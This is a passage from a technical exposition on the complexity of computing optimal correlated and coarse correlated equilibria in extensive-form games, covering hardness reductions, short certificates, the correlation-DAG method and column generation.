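Every pair of plans loses on at least one of the three clauses, and randomizing over pairs can't do better than the best pair. Each player's expected payoff is therefore at most 2/3, and welfare is at most 4/3. If we drop the third clause, setting x to false and y to true satisfies the formula. Player 1 can then pick "not x" from the first clause and y from the second, and welfare is 2.

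For a formula with m clauses, the best welfare is 2 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 2(1 − 1/m) if it isn't. An algorithm that finds the best NFCCE therefore also decides satisfiability.

The two players always receive the same payoff, so neither can gain by deviating from the pair of plans that is best for both. That pair is a Nash equilibrium, and it is also optimal for NFCE, EFCE, EFCCE and NFCCE. Incentives therefore add no difficulty, and the only hard part is finding the pair.

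The balance equations cannot replace that search. Suppose each variable is true half the time, and Player 1 picks each literal of a two-literal clause half the time. The equations allow the chosen literal to be true every time, just as they allowed the players to win every deal in the two-bit game. The players then always win on the second and third clauses and win half the time on "not x", so the relaxed program gives a welfare of 2/3 · (1 + 1 + 1/2) = 5/3 instead of 4/3. If every clause contains at least two different variables, the relaxed program gives 2 whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

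The hardness result depends on the chance move. Because of that move, a pair of pure plans leads to a different leaf for each clause, and the plans must be chosen to do well at all of these leaves together. If there were no chance move, each pair would lead to a single leaf, and an algorithm could go through the leaves one at a time.

### Even a rough answer is hard

A designer might settle for an equilibrium with, say, a tenth of the best possible welfare. Celli and colleagues, in *Learning to Correlate*, rule out even much weaker guarantees. They add an opening move to the satisfiability game, in which Player 1 stays out or goes in:

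| Play | Player 1 | Player 2 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | 1 | −1 + ε | ε |
| In, and the literal is true | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| In, and the literal is false | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the formula is satisfiable, the mediator can tell Player 1 to enter and recommend a satisfying pair of plans. Both players get 1, their highest possible payoff, so this is an equilibrium with welfare 2.

If the formula isn't satisfiable, Player 1 earns less than 1 on average by going in (at most 2/3 with the three clauses above). Player 1 can refuse the mediator's plan and stay out for a certain payoff of 1, so in every NFCCE Player 1 always stays out and welfare is ε. Celli and colleagues set ε to 2^(−η), where η is the size of the formula. For η = 50, the optimal welfare is 2 if the formula is satisfiable and less than 10⁻¹⁵ if it isn't.

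An algorithm that always came within a factor of η³ of the optimum could tell these cases apart, because it would have to return an NFCCE with welfare of at least 2/125,000 for a satisfiable formula. The same is true for any other polynomial factor once η is large enough. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an NFCCE within a polynomial factor of the optimum, which means the problem is not in Poly-APX. An additive guarantee is no easier, since an algorithm that always came within 1 of the optimum would also separate 2 from ε.

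These arguments also apply to EFCCE. If the formula is satisfiable, the satisfying plans give every player their highest payoff, so they also form an EFCCE. If it isn't, every EFCCE has welfare ε because it is also an NFCCE.

The proof relies on strict incentives. With the three clauses above, a designer who ignored gains of up to 1/3 from refusing could send Player 1 in and get a welfare of 4/3.

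"Always stay out" is the worst NFCCE of this game, whatever the formula. Any better NFCCE must sometimes have Player 1 enter. Player 1 accepts this only if the literal is then true for every clause that chance might pick, so Player 2's plan in such a draw is a satisfying assignment. Finding an NFCCE even slightly better than the worst therefore solves the satisfiability problem.

Barman and Ligett had found the same pattern in one-shot games with many players and a compact description. In such games, finding a coarse correlated equilibrium with welfare strictly above that of the worst one is NP-hard, even if the equilibrium conditions only have to hold approximately. They also describe conditions under which a near-optimal approximate correlated equilibrium is easy to find, and apply these conditions to aggregative games, where each player's payoff depends on their own action and a summary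 of everyone's actions, such as the total.

### A third player instead of chance

The problem remains hard without chance moves if there is a third player. Player 3 picks the clause instead of chance, and gets a payoff of 1 if the literal is false and 0 if it is true. Players 1 and 2 have the same payoffs as before.

If the formula is satisfiable, the mediator recommends a satisfying pair of plans. Player 3 gets 0 whichever clause they pick, so they gain nothing by refusing. Welfare is 2.

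With the three unsatisfiable clauses, every pair of plans fails on at least one clause. If Player 3 refuses and picks a clause at random, they find a failing one with probability at least 1/3. In any NFCCE, accepting must be worth at least as much to Player 3, so the literal is false at least 1/3 of the time. Welfare is therefore at most 2/3 · 2 + 1/3 · 1 = 5/3. Adding the opening choice between in and out, with a payoff of 0 for Player 3 after "out", makes approximation hard for three players as well.

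Celli and colleagues state this theorem but use a different construction, in which Player 1 names the clause and Player 3 can try to guess it. With three clauses, Player 3 gains 3 for a correct guess and loses 3/2 for a wrong one, so Player 1 has to name each clause equally often, as chance would.

As printed, this construction doesn't prove the theorem. A mediator can't match its plans to a chance move, but it can match Player 2's truth values to the clause it has Player 1 name. For the three clauses above, it could draw each of these with probability 1/3:

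- Player 1 names "not x", and x is false.
- Player 1 names "x or y" and picks x, and x is true.
- Player 1 names "x or not y" and picks x, and x is true.

The literal is always true, so Players 1 and 2 each get 1. Player 3's expected payoff from guessing is 1/3 · 3 − 2/3 · 3/2 = 0, the same as from not guessing. This is an NFCCE with welfare 2, although the formula can't be satisfied. Letting Player 3 choose the clause removes the problem, because Player 3 can then refuse and aim at any clause that the drawn plans fail.

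### Short certificates

These reductions show that the problem is at least as hard as satisfiability. Cheval and colleagues show that the threshold version, which asks whether some equilibrium reaches a given social welfare, is also no harder than satisfiability. It is therefore NP-complete for NFCCE, EFCCE, EFCE, AFCCE and AFCE in games with chance moves and any number of players.

The new part of the proof is that every "yes" answer has a short certificate. Cheval and colleagues prove that a short list of joint plans is always enough, even though the equilibrium itself may assign positive probability to exponentially many.

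The first step is to keep only the numbers that affect welfare and incentives. For each leaf, one number gives the probability that the drawn plans lead there, leaving out the probabilities of chance moves. The other numbers are the probabilities that appear in the incentive inequalities for a player who has stopped following the mediator.

This list can be far shorter than the correlation plan, whose length is polynomial only if the number of players is fixed. Suppose chance picks two of twenty players, and each of the two chooses between two actions without knowing who the other is. The tree has 190 · 4 = 760 leaves. Each player has three sequences, counting the empty one. Chance can pick any two players, so every combination of sequences is relevant and the correlation plan has 3²⁰ entries, about 3.5 billion. Cheval and colleagues' list for NFCCE has 800 numbers, one for each leaf and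 one for each of the forty single actions.

By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in d-dimensional space is a weighted average of at most d + 1 of those points. Each joint plan corresponds to a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, and a distribution over joint plans corresponds to the weighted average of their points. In the twenty-player game, at most 801 of the 1,048,576 joint plans are therefore enough to reproduce the welfare and all the NFCCE incentives of any distribution. In the smallest Sheriff game, where the correlation plan has 3,717 entries, 3,718 of the 1,216,512 combinations are enough.

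The certificate is the list of joint plans, without their probabilities. To check it, we solve a linear program whose variables are the probabilities of the listed plans and the usual values v for the incentives. If the optimum reaches the target, the answer is "yes". For a satisfiable formula, the certificate can be a single pair of plans that contains a satisfying assignment.

A mediator can therefore carry out an optimal NFCCE or EFCCE without storing an exponentially long list of plans, but finding which plans to store is hard.

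### The agent form is hard even without chance

In two-player games without chance moves, finding an optimal NFCCE, EFCCE or EFCE is easy. Cheval and colleagues prove that finding an optimal AFCCE or AFCE in these games is not, which answers a question von Stengel and Forges left open for AFCE.

The proof again turns a formula into a game, this time between a spoiler and an assigner. The spoiler either ends the game at once or picks a clause and then a literal from it. The assigner sees only the literal's variable and sets it to true or false. If the spoiler ended the game or the literal is true, the spoiler gets −1 and the assigner gets 2. If the literal is false, both get 0. Welfare is therefore at most 1.

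The formula with the clauses "not x" and "x or y" is satisfied when x is false and y is true. The mediator recommends that the assigner choose these values and that the spoiler end the game. It also recommends that the spoiler pick "not x" from the first clause and y from the second, if play gets there. In the agent form, a spoiler who refuses to end the game can choose the clause, but a separate agent then follows the mediator and picks a true literal. The spoiler gets −1 either way, so this is an AFCCE with welfare 1.

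With the three unsatisfiable clauses, an AFCCE with welfare 1 would always give the spoiler −1. But in every drawn pair of plans, the recommended literal is false for at least one clause. One of the three clauses therefore fails with probability at least 1/3, and a spoiler who refuses at the start and picks that clause gets at least −2/3, which is more than −1. So no AFCCE has welfare 1, and solving the threshold problem decides whether the formula is satisfiable. Cheval and colleagues also show that this game has a pure AFCCE, in which the mediator draws a single joint plan with certainty, only if the formula is satisfiable.

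The argument fails for NFCCE and EFCCE because a spoiler who refuses at the start can also choose the literal. In both formulas above, one clause contains x and another contains "not x". A spoiler who refuses can pick one of these two literals at random, which is then false half the time, whatever the assigner does. The spoiler must therefore get at least −1/2 in any NFCCE. This limits welfare to 1/2 whether or not the formula is satisfiable, so the threshold of 1 cannot distinguish the two cases.

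An optimal AFCCE is hard to find because the recommendations at decisions that play never reaches still bind the player's other agents. The mediator must make all these recommendations consistent with one another, just as it must choose a literal for every clause.

### Where each problem stands

The table combines Cheval and colleagues' overview with two later results on NFCE. "Best" refers to the threshold problem, and the last column covers games with any number of players, with or without chance moves.

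| Concept | Any equilibrium | Best: two players, no chance | Best: two players, with chance | Best: general games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCCE | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| EFCCE | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| EFCE | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| AFCCE and AFCE | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
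| NFCE | In PPAD | NP-hard | NP-hard | EXPTIME-hard |

For NFCCE, EFCCE and EFCE, the column for two players with chance describes the worst case, and triangle-free games can still be solved in polynomial time. NFCCE and EFCCE have the same entries, although EFCCE can take more computation in practice.

### Normal-form correlated equilibrium

In an NFCE, the players read their whole plans before deciding whether to follow them. In 2025, Cheval and colleagues proved that the threshold problem for NFCE is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof needs chance moves and an unlimited number of players. An earlier version also covered games without chance moves, but Cheval and colleagues withdrew that claim after finding a gap.

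Part of the construction shows why it matters that players can read the plan. The mediator assigns truth values to variables x₁, x₂, …. Player i's plan contains the values of all the variables before xᵢ, and player i can bet on xᵢ at even odds. The mediator cannot reach the target welfare if any player has a reason to bet. A player who has read the plan would bet whenever the earlier values gave any information about xᵢ, so each variable must be true exactly half the time, whatever the earlier values are. The mediator can achieve this only by drawing every possible assignment with equal probability, and twenty variables have more than a million possible assignments.

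In a coarse equilibrium, players decide whether to follow their recommendations before seeing them, so drawing "all true" or "all false" with probability 1/2 each would be enough to remove any reason to bet. The short certificates that exist for coarse equilibria have no counterpart for normal-form correlated equilibria (NFCEs), because an optimal NFCE can require an exponentially long list of joint plans.

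*Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, from November 2026, reports that Horn has since strengthened the lower bound to EXPTIME-hardness. Some problems solvable in exponential time provably cannot be solved in polynomial time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can find the best NFCE in every game, even if P = NP. For the coarse concepts, ruling out a polynomial-time algorithm still requires assuming that P ≠ NP.

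The same paper shows that the problem of finding any NFCE is in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is among the hardest problems in this class. The algorithm first finds a very accurate approximate Nash equilibrium, which is also a PPAD problem. It then reduces the equilibrium to a short list of joint plans and solves a linear program for exact probabilities on that list. In a tree with N leaves, the list has at most 1 + N(N − 1) entries, so every game has some NFCE with a short description, even when the best NFCE has no short description.

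Membership in PPAD is an upper bound on the problem's complexity, so a polynomial-time algorithm may still exist. The paper proves a matching lower bound only for algorithms that must return an NFCE with at most a prescribed number of joint plans.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove a similar result for polytope games, where each player chooses a point in a region defined by linear inequalities. Finding an approximate correlated equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete if the answer must be a list of polynomial length and the permitted error is small enough. Extensive-form games are a special case, because their sequence-form strategies form such a region, but hardness for polytope games in general doesn't imply hardness for extensive-form games. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) still lists the extensive-form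 case as open.

Some games with many strategies are easier. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for approximate NFCEs in games where everyone sees the current state and the numbers of players and rounds are fixed. The algorithm relies on solving each state separately, which isn't possible when players have private information.

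### What this means for the coarse concepts

The EXPTIME result and the PPAD results do not show that an NFCCE or EFCCE is hard to compute. Every NFCE is also an NFCCE and an EFCCE, but an algorithm looking for a coarse equilibrium can return one that isn't an NFCE. Finding the best NFCE is also a different problem from finding the best NFCCE or EFCCE, because those sets are larger. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* notes that ordinary learning methods approach coarse equilibria even when each player has exponentially many strategies.

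*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* cites proofs that coarse equilibria of extensive-form games are hard to find if the mediator may mix only a small number of independent strategy profiles. A designer who requires such a simple description may be unable to use the fast algorithm that otherwise finds some equilibrium.

Finding the best NFCCE or EFCCE is NP-hard, but this result describes the worst case over all games. In the satisfiability game, Player 1 privately knows the clause and Player 2 privately knows the variable, so private information grows with the formula. A game tree of the same size with little private information can be much easier to solve.

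## Tracking what is publicly known, and why EFCCE costs more than NFCCE

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues published an exact method for games with long trees but little private information, and a journal version followed in 2025. It works for any number of players, with or without private chance moves. The computation it needs can grow exponentially with k, the number of private states the players could be in at a publicly known point of the game. For NFCCE, the base of that exponential depends only on the number of actions, but for EFCCE it also grows with the length of the game.

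### The mediator as a forgetful player

The method first adds the mediator to the game as a player, forming a mediator-augmented game. The mediator moves on behalf of everyone who accepts its advice, and its payoff is the designer's objective, such as welfare. The original players only choose whether to refuse and how to play if they do. At most one of them may refuse, because the equilibrium conditions cover deviations by only one player at a time.

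For NFCCE, the augmented game starts with a round in which each player can refuse. The rest of the game consists of one copy of the original tree for the case where nobody has refused and one for each player who might have refused. For EFCCE and EFCE, players can refuse at every information set, before the mediator's recommendation in EFCCE and after it in EFCE. All three augmented games have size polynomial in the size of the original.

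A strategy for the mediator is an equilibrium of the original game exactly when accepting every recommendation is a best response for every player. The designer therefore needs the best mediator strategy that meets this condition.

A mediator with ordinary memory could use Player 1's bit to choose Player 2's move in the two-bit game, which the equilibrium concepts don't allow. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues give the mediator exactly one information set for each information set of the original game. When it advises Player 2, it has to forget Player 1's bit, the move it chose for Player 1, and whether Player 1 refused. A pure strategy for this mediator is a joint plan, and a mixed strategy is a distribution over joint plans.

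Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2022) explain in *Team Belief DAG* that a forgetful player is equivalent to a team whose members agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate during play. In the two-bit game, the team would be two advisers, one for each player. *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (2023) uses the same framework for a wider class of problems, including auctions, and obtains optimal correlation by letting the mediator forget. Cheval and colleagues note that finding the optimum takes only polynomial time under some other rules for the mediator.

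The sequence form requires perfect recall, and unless P = NP, some forgetful players have no comparably short description. The method therefore replaces the forgetful mediator with one that has perfect recall but learns only public facts. This new mediator must choose moves for all of a player's possible private states at once.

### Public states and k

To find out what is public, we compare nodes at the same level of the tree. We link two nodes if some information set contains a node at or below each of them. A player at that information set can't tell which of the two nodes play went through. A public state is a group of nodes connected by a chain of such links. The method assumes that no information set spans several levels.

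A player's private state at a node is the last information set they reached on the way there, or the node's own information set if it is their turn. The information complexity k is the largest number of different private states, over all players, in any one public state.

The journal version uses the same example that distinguished the NFCCE, EFCCE and EFCE earlier. Player 1 sees a draw of left or right and then moves. Player 2 sees only that move and replies. If the draw and Player 1's move were both left, Player 1 also guesses the reply.

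| Public state | Player 1's private states | Player 2's private states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance has drawn | Saw left, saw right | None yet | 2 |
| Player 1 went left | Saw left, saw right | Saw a left move | 3 |
| Player 1 went right | Saw left, saw right | Saw a right move | 3 |
| Player 1 has to guess | About to guess | Saw a left move | 2 |

So k = 3. The two nodes in the first row belong together because Player 2 can't tell them apart after Player 1's move.

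In many games k has a simple interpretation. In three-player Kuhn poker with four cards, each player may hold any of the four cards, so k = 3 × 4 = 12. In Battleship on a 3 × 2 grid, each of the two players' ships may be in any of six squares, so k = 2 × 6 = 12, whether the game lasts two rounds or four. In the ride-sharing game, k can grow with the length of the game because the drivers usually can't see each other's moves. On one of the maps, k rises from 15 to 40 when each driver makes three moves instead of two.

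### Building the graph

The method represents the mediator's decisions as a directed acyclic graph (a network of one-way arrows with no loops), which Zhang and colleagues call the correlation DAG. Each decision point is a belief, which is a set of positions that play could be in, given the public facts and the advice chosen so far. Each position consists of a node of the game tree and a record of who, if anyone, has refused.

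The graph for NFCCE in the example game takes three steps:

1. **After the draw.** The mediator chooses a move for Player 1 after a left draw and another after a right draw. We write LR for "left after a left draw, right after a right draw". The four choices are LL, LR, RL and RR.
2. **After Player 1's move.** Everyone now knows whether Player 1 went left or right. If Player 1 went left, the belief records which draws would have led here under the advice: both after LL, only a left draw after LR, only a right draw after RL, and neither after RR. The mediator must choose a reply for Player 2 even after RR, because Player 1 may have refused and gone left anyway. There are four similar beliefs after a right move.
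3. **At the guess.** Player 1 guesses only after a left draw and a left move, so the advice must have been LL or LR. What it said about a right draw no longer matters. The paths from LL and LR therefore merge, and only two beliefs remain, one for each reply recommended to Player 2.

| Public state | Beliefs | Choices at each | Total choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance has drawn | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Player 1 went left | 4 | 2 | 8 |
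| Player 1 went right | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Player 1 has to guess | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The graph has 24 choices, compared with 2⁵ = 32 joint plans. The saving is small here because the game is short. In longer games, the paths can merge repeatedly.

For instance, suppose chance deals each of two players a private bit, and the players then make ten public moves in turn, each with two options. There are 1,023 public states at which someone moves. The player to move has an information set for each value of their bit, so there are 2,046 information sets and 2²⁰⁴⁶ joint plans. But k is only 4, so each public state adds at most 3⁴ = 81 combinations of a belief and a choice to the NFCCE graph, for a total of at most 82,863. Such a game contains triangles, so it fails the earlier test for exact balance equations. Zhang and colleagues believe they were the first to give a polynomial-time algorithm for games of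 this kind, even with two players and two private types each.

### From flows to a linear program

The mediator randomises by sending one unit of flow into the graph. At each belief, the incoming flow divides among the available choices. The full flow from each choice then goes to every public observation that could follow it, for the same reason that the seller in the used-car game needs a full set of instructions for each condition of the car.

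In the example, let f(s) be the flow on the advice s for Player 1, and let g(s, r) and h(s, r) be the flows on the reply r after a left and a right move. Let q(r, t) be the flow on the guess t when the recommended reply to a left move is r. All flows are at least 0, and they satisfy

- f(LL) + f(LR) + f(RL) + f(RR) = 1
- g(s, left) + g(s, right) = f(s), for each of the four s
- h(s, left) + h(s, right) = f(s), for each of the four s
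- q(r, left) + q(r, right) = g(LL, r) + g(LR, r), for each reply r

The last line contains the merged paths.

We can turn any flow that satisfies these 11 equations into a way to draw plans. The mediator draws s with probability f(s), then draws the two replies separately with probabilities g(s, r)/f(s) and h(s, r)/f(s). If Player 1's plan goes left after a left draw, the mediator draws the guess with probability q(r, t) divided by the total flow into that belief. Choices that receive no flow can be filled in arbitrarily. The result is always one complete plan for each player, so the flow describes a possible correlation plan. Conversely, we can get a flow from any distribution over joint plans by adding up the probabilities of the plans that make each choice.

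The entries of the correlation plan are sums of flows. If Player 1 refuses and goes left, for example, Player 2 replies left with probability

g(LL, left) + g(LR, left) + g(RL, left) + g(RR, left).

For the two-code NFCCE described earlier, the flows include f(LR) = f(RL) = 1/2 and g(LR, left) = g(RL, right) = 1/2, so the sum above is 1/2. Therefore, if Player 1 refuses and always goes left, they match the draw half the time and earn the bonus a quarter of the time, which gives the 3/4 stated earlier.

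The linear program keeps its objective and incentive inequalities, but the flow equations replace the condition that ξ is a valid correlation plan. Each entry of ξ is a sum of flows. Zhang and colleagues prove in the 2022 version that this replacement is exact for NFCCE, EFCCE and EFCE, each with its own graph.

The flow equations also correct the relaxed answer in the two-bit game. Every flow corresponds to a mixture of complete joint plans, and no joint plan wins more than three of the four deals, so the program returns the true optimum of 1.5.

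### How large the graph can get

The size bounds come from counting what a belief and a choice must specify for each of the k private states in a public state.

For NFCCE, a player's advice either doesn't lead to a given private state or leads there and recommends one of b actions, which makes b + 1 possibilities. A player who refuses the advice before play can reach the private state anyway, so it doesn't matter where the advice departs from the path to that state.

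For EFCCE, the mediator does need to know where the advice leaves the path to an information set, because that determines which refusals are possible. Suppose the advice leaves the path at the fourth decision. A player who refuses at any of the first four decisions can still reach the information set, but a player who accepts all four pieces of advice can't. In a tree of depth d, there are at most d − 1 earlier decisions where the advice could leave the path, which makes b + d − 1 possibilities in total.

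For EFCE, the mediator also has to know which move it recommended where the player deviated. Zhang and colleagues allow b possibilities for that move, for a total of b(d − 1) + b = bd.

| Concept | Bound, up to polynomial factors | With b = 2, d = 10, k = 5 | Bound with public player actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFCCE | (b + 1)ᵏ | 243 | 3ᵏ |
| EFCCE | (b + d − 1)ᵏ | 161,051 | dᵏ |
| EFCE | (bd)ᵏ | 3,200,000 | No improvement |

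Here d is the number of moves on the longest path from the root to a leaf. The 2022 version also counts the root, so its EFCCE bound of (b + d − 2)ᵏ is the same result.

Part of the difference between EFCCE and EFCE in the table comes from a loose count, since only b − 1 of the b moves at a decision leave the path. With two actions, a player who leaves the path must have been recommended the other action, so a tighter count gives 161,051 for EFCE too. The difference between NFCCE and EFCCE remains.

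The better bounds in the last column apply when every move a player makes becomes common knowledge, as in poker. We can then replace a choice among eight actions with three public yes-or-no choices, which reduces b to 2 and makes the tree somewhat longer, but doesn't increase k. For EFCCE, the extra steps don't give players more places to refuse, because they can still refuse only at decisions of the original game. The replacement doesn't work for EFCE, since some deviations that depend on the complete recommendation have no counterpart in the new tree. With b = 10, d = 10 and k = 5, public actions reduce the NFCCE bound from 161,051 to 243 and the EFCCE bound from 2,476,099 to 100,000, while the EFCE bound stays at ten billion.

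For any fixed k, all of these bounds are polynomial in the size of the tree, but they are too large to be useful when the players have many possible private states. In two-player Texas hold'em, each player may hold any of 1,326 pairs of cards, so k is at least 2,652 and even 3ᵏ is impractically large.

### What the graphs look like in practice

The 2022 version reports the number of arrows in the graphs for several test games:

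| Game | Leaves | k | NFCCE | EFCCE | EFCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheriff, smallest version | 396 | 12 | 3,059 | 8,177 | 6,227 |
| Sheriff, with a third round | 2,376 | 12 | 19,187 | 75,479 | 52,559 |
| Battleship, 3 × 2 grid, 2 rounds | 19,116 | 12 | 93,121 | 368,773 | 499,667 |
| Battleship, 3 × 2 grid, 4 rounds | 969,516 | 12 | 6,531,150 | 43,551,248 | 49,063,556 |
| Ride-sharing, 2 moves per driver | 400 | 15 | 10,366 | 10,366 | 8,846 |
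| Ride-sharing, 3 moves per driver | 4,356 | 40 | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory |

The graphs are far smaller than the bounds. In Battleship with six squares to choose from, the NFCCE bound is 7¹², almost 14 billion, not counting any polynomial factor.

In Battleship, going from two to four rounds raises the number of arrows per leaf from about 5 to 7 for NFCCE and from about 19 to 45 for EFCCE. But a larger bound doesn't always mean a larger graph. In Sheriff, the EFCE graph is smaller than the EFCCE graph, and in the shorter ride-sharing game the NFCCE and EFCCE graphs are the same size. The method runs fastest when k is small, and the longer ride-sharing game needs a different approach even though it has only 4,356 leaves.

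### Games where k is a poor guide

The graph can stay small even when k is large. In two-player games whose chance moves are all public, k can grow with the tree, but Zhang and colleagues prove in the journal version that the graph stays polynomial in size for all three concepts. Farina and Sandholm had already used the balance equations to show that these games are easy.

The graph in the 2022 version lacked this property and could become exponentially large even without chance moves. It divided beliefs by public states, which contain every node that some strategy could reach. The journal version uses only the nodes that are possible given the advice already chosen.

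An example from *Team Belief DAG* shows why this helps. One action leads to nodes C, E and G, and another to D, F and H. Information sets link the six nodes in a chain, C–D–E–F–G–H, so all six belong to one public state. But once the team has chosen the first action, D, F and H can't be reached, and no links remain between C, E and G. The graph can then treat each of these three nodes separately instead of listing every combination of choices. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can make the graph exponentially smaller and never makes it much larger.

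Private chance moves can still make the graph much larger than necessary. In the used-car game with twenty grades of car, the mediator's first belief covers every grade, because the buyer can't tell them apart. The mediator must choose between keeping and offering for all twenty grades at once, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 choices. But this game is triangle-free, and its correlation plan has only 243 entries. The graph follows the order of moves in the tree, so the mediator can't settle the buyer's answer first. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a single construction could be efficient both for triangle-free games and for games with small k. For a two-player game, it therefore makes sense to run the triangle test before building the graph.

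### One refusal or many

NFCCE and EFCCE also differ in how many entries the linear program needs for each leaf. Under both concepts, one entry gives the probability that the drawn plans lead to the leaf. NFCCE adds one entry per player, for a refusal before play. For EFCCE, Cheval and colleagues instead count one additional entry for every information set on the path to the leaf. If two players each make fifty decisions on that path, NFCCE needs 3 entries and EFCCE needs 101.

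A hundred entries per leaf are difficult to handle because they must all come from the same distribution over joint plans, and together they give much more information about it. Their number alone is not a problem, since it is polynomial.

Suppose a player can stop or continue at each of n + 1 decisions in a row, and another player moves only if the first has always continued. For NFCCE, the mediator needs to know only whether the first player's plan continues to the end. For EFCCE, it needs to know where the plan first stops, if it does, which makes n + 2 possibilities. If the first player also has one of three private types, there are 2³ = 8 combinations for NFCCE and (n + 2)³ for EFCCE. With n = 1,000, EFCCE has over a billion combinations, although k hasn't changed.

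Zhang and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about the clique problem, no representation can avoid this growth in general.

### Hiding a clique in the refusals

A clique is a group of vertices in a network that are all joined to each other. The clique problem is to decide whether a network with n vertices contains a clique of size m. Trying every group of m vertices takes time that grows roughly like nᵐ. Most researchers believe that the problem has no fixed-parameter tractable algorithm, meaning one that runs in time f(m) times a polynomial in n whose degree doesn't depend on m.

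The reduction uses this two-player game:

1. Chance picks a slot j₁ from 1 to m and shows it to Player 1.
2. Player 1 has n + 1 decisions in a row, each to exit or continue. Exiting ends the game.
3. If Player 1 always continues, chance picks a slot j₂ from 1 to m and shows it to Player 2.
4. Player 2 has n decisions in a row, each to exit or continue, and exiting again ends the game.

Each player's plan specifies, for each slot, the first decision at which to exit. We interpret an exit at decision v as encoding vertex v, so a plan can encode one vertex for each slot. Each player has at most m private states at any publicly known point, so k = 2m regardless of how many vertices the network has. Each decision has only two actions.

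To test for a clique, we need the probability that Player 1's plan names v₁ in slot j₁ while Player 2's plan names v₂ in slot j₂. Play itself never reveals such a pair, because Player 2 doesn't move if Player 1 exits. The EFCCE refusal entries do reveal it. Let R(v) be the entry for the leaf where Player 2 exits at v₂ after Player 1 has refused at decision v and continued to the end. It equals the probability that Player 1's plan continues at every decision before v and that Player 2's plan exits at v₂. Therefore

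R(v₁) − R(v₁ + 1)

is the probability that Player 1's plan exits exactly at v₁ and Player 2's exits at v₂. The extra decision, number n + 1, makes this subtraction possible when v₁ = n.

For EFCE, the single entry for the case where Player 1 hears "exit" at v₁ but continues gives the same probability. For NFCCE, no combination of entries gives it. When Player 1 refuses before play, the entries give how often Player 2's plan exits at v₂, but not where Player 1's plan would have exited in the same draw.

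The objective checks the two plans against each other for every pair of slots. If the slots are the same, the players must name the same vertex. If the slots differ, they must name two vertices that are joined. The score is the fraction of the m² checks that succeed. A score of 1 means that the named vertices form a clique of size m, and any such clique gives a score of 1. (The published proof subtracts the two R terms in the opposite order and also averages over the vertices, but both slips are easy to correct.)

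For example, take four vertices joined in a square, 1–2–3–4–1, and look for a clique of size 3. If both players name 1, 2 and 3 in the three slots, seven of the nine checks succeed. The two that fail compare 1 with 3, once in each order. No other plans do better, so the maximum is 7/9. If we add a line between 1 and 3, all nine checks succeed.

An algorithm that maximises any linear function over EFCCE or EFCE correlation plans in time f(k) times a polynomial in the size of the tree would therefore also solve the clique problem in time of that form. For NFCCE, the graph gives such an algorithm whenever the number of actions is fixed, because (b + 1)ᵏ doesn't depend on the depth.

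### How far the theorem goes

Theorem 5 in the journal version, like Theorem 4.10 in the 2022 version, is about maximising an arbitrary linear function over all EFCCE or EFCE correlation plans, whether or not they are equilibria. It does not prove that finding the best EFCCE or EFCE is equally hard.

The clique objective gives weight to what would happen after a refusal, whereas welfare depends only on the leaves that play reaches when everyone accepts. In the linear program for the best EFCCE, the refusal entries appear only in the incentive inequalities, where the players' payoffs determine their coefficients. The reduction doesn't specify any payoffs, so it has no incentive inequalities. To extend the result, someone would have to find payoffs for which the best equilibrium reveals whether the network has a clique.

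Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit directly after the proof, but in their introduction they write that matching the NFCCE bound is impossible for the other two concepts under standard assumptions. In the journal abstract they also claim a "fundamental complexity gap" without the qualification. The theorem does separate the sets of correlation plans that the linear programs use. It also applies to every technique they know of for finding an optimal EFCCE, since each could also optimise an arbitrary linear function over those plans. A method that exploited the special form of the welfare objective might still find an optimal EFCCE in time f(k) times a polynomial, even though the problem is NP-complete when k is unrestricted.

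## Adding strategies one at a time

Column generation finds the short list of joint plans that an optimal equilibrium needs. It starts with a few joint plans, solves the linear program with only those plans, and uses the solution to search for another plan worth adding. It repeats this until no plan would help. The name comes from the linear program's table of coefficients, in which each variable has its own column.

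### Prices for refusals

Suppose we have solved the NFCCE program with only some of the joint plans in it. The dual solution then contains a weight cᵢ and a refusal strategy yᵢ for each player i. The strategy yᵢ is the refusal that limits the mediator, and cᵢ is the welfare that the mediator could add per unit of gain if it were allowed to let player i gain by refusing. We can use these prices to score any joint plan π, including those not yet in the program:

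score(π) = W(π) + Σ over i of cᵢ · [Uᵢ(π) − Uᵢ(yᵢ, π₋ᵢ)] − γ

Here W(π) is the plan's welfare, π₋ᵢ is the other player's part of the plan, and γ is the best welfare found so far. A plan's score is high if its welfare is high or if it makes accepting more attractive than the refusals yᵢ. If no plan has a positive score, the current solution is also optimal for the full program.

The give-or-keep game has twelve joint plans. We start with the Nash equilibrium in which Player 2 plays Lh and Player 1 guesses h and would keep after R. In every round below, c₂ = 0 is a valid dual value for Player 2's refusals.

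| Round | Plan added | Best welfare | c₁ and Player 1's refusal y₁ | Highest score of any plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lh; guess h, keep | 4 | 0 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| 2 | R; guess h, give | 4 | 8; guess h, keep | 4 + 8 · (4 − 0) − 4 = 32 |
| 3 | Lt; guess t, keep | 28/3 | 8/3; guess at random, keep | 0 |

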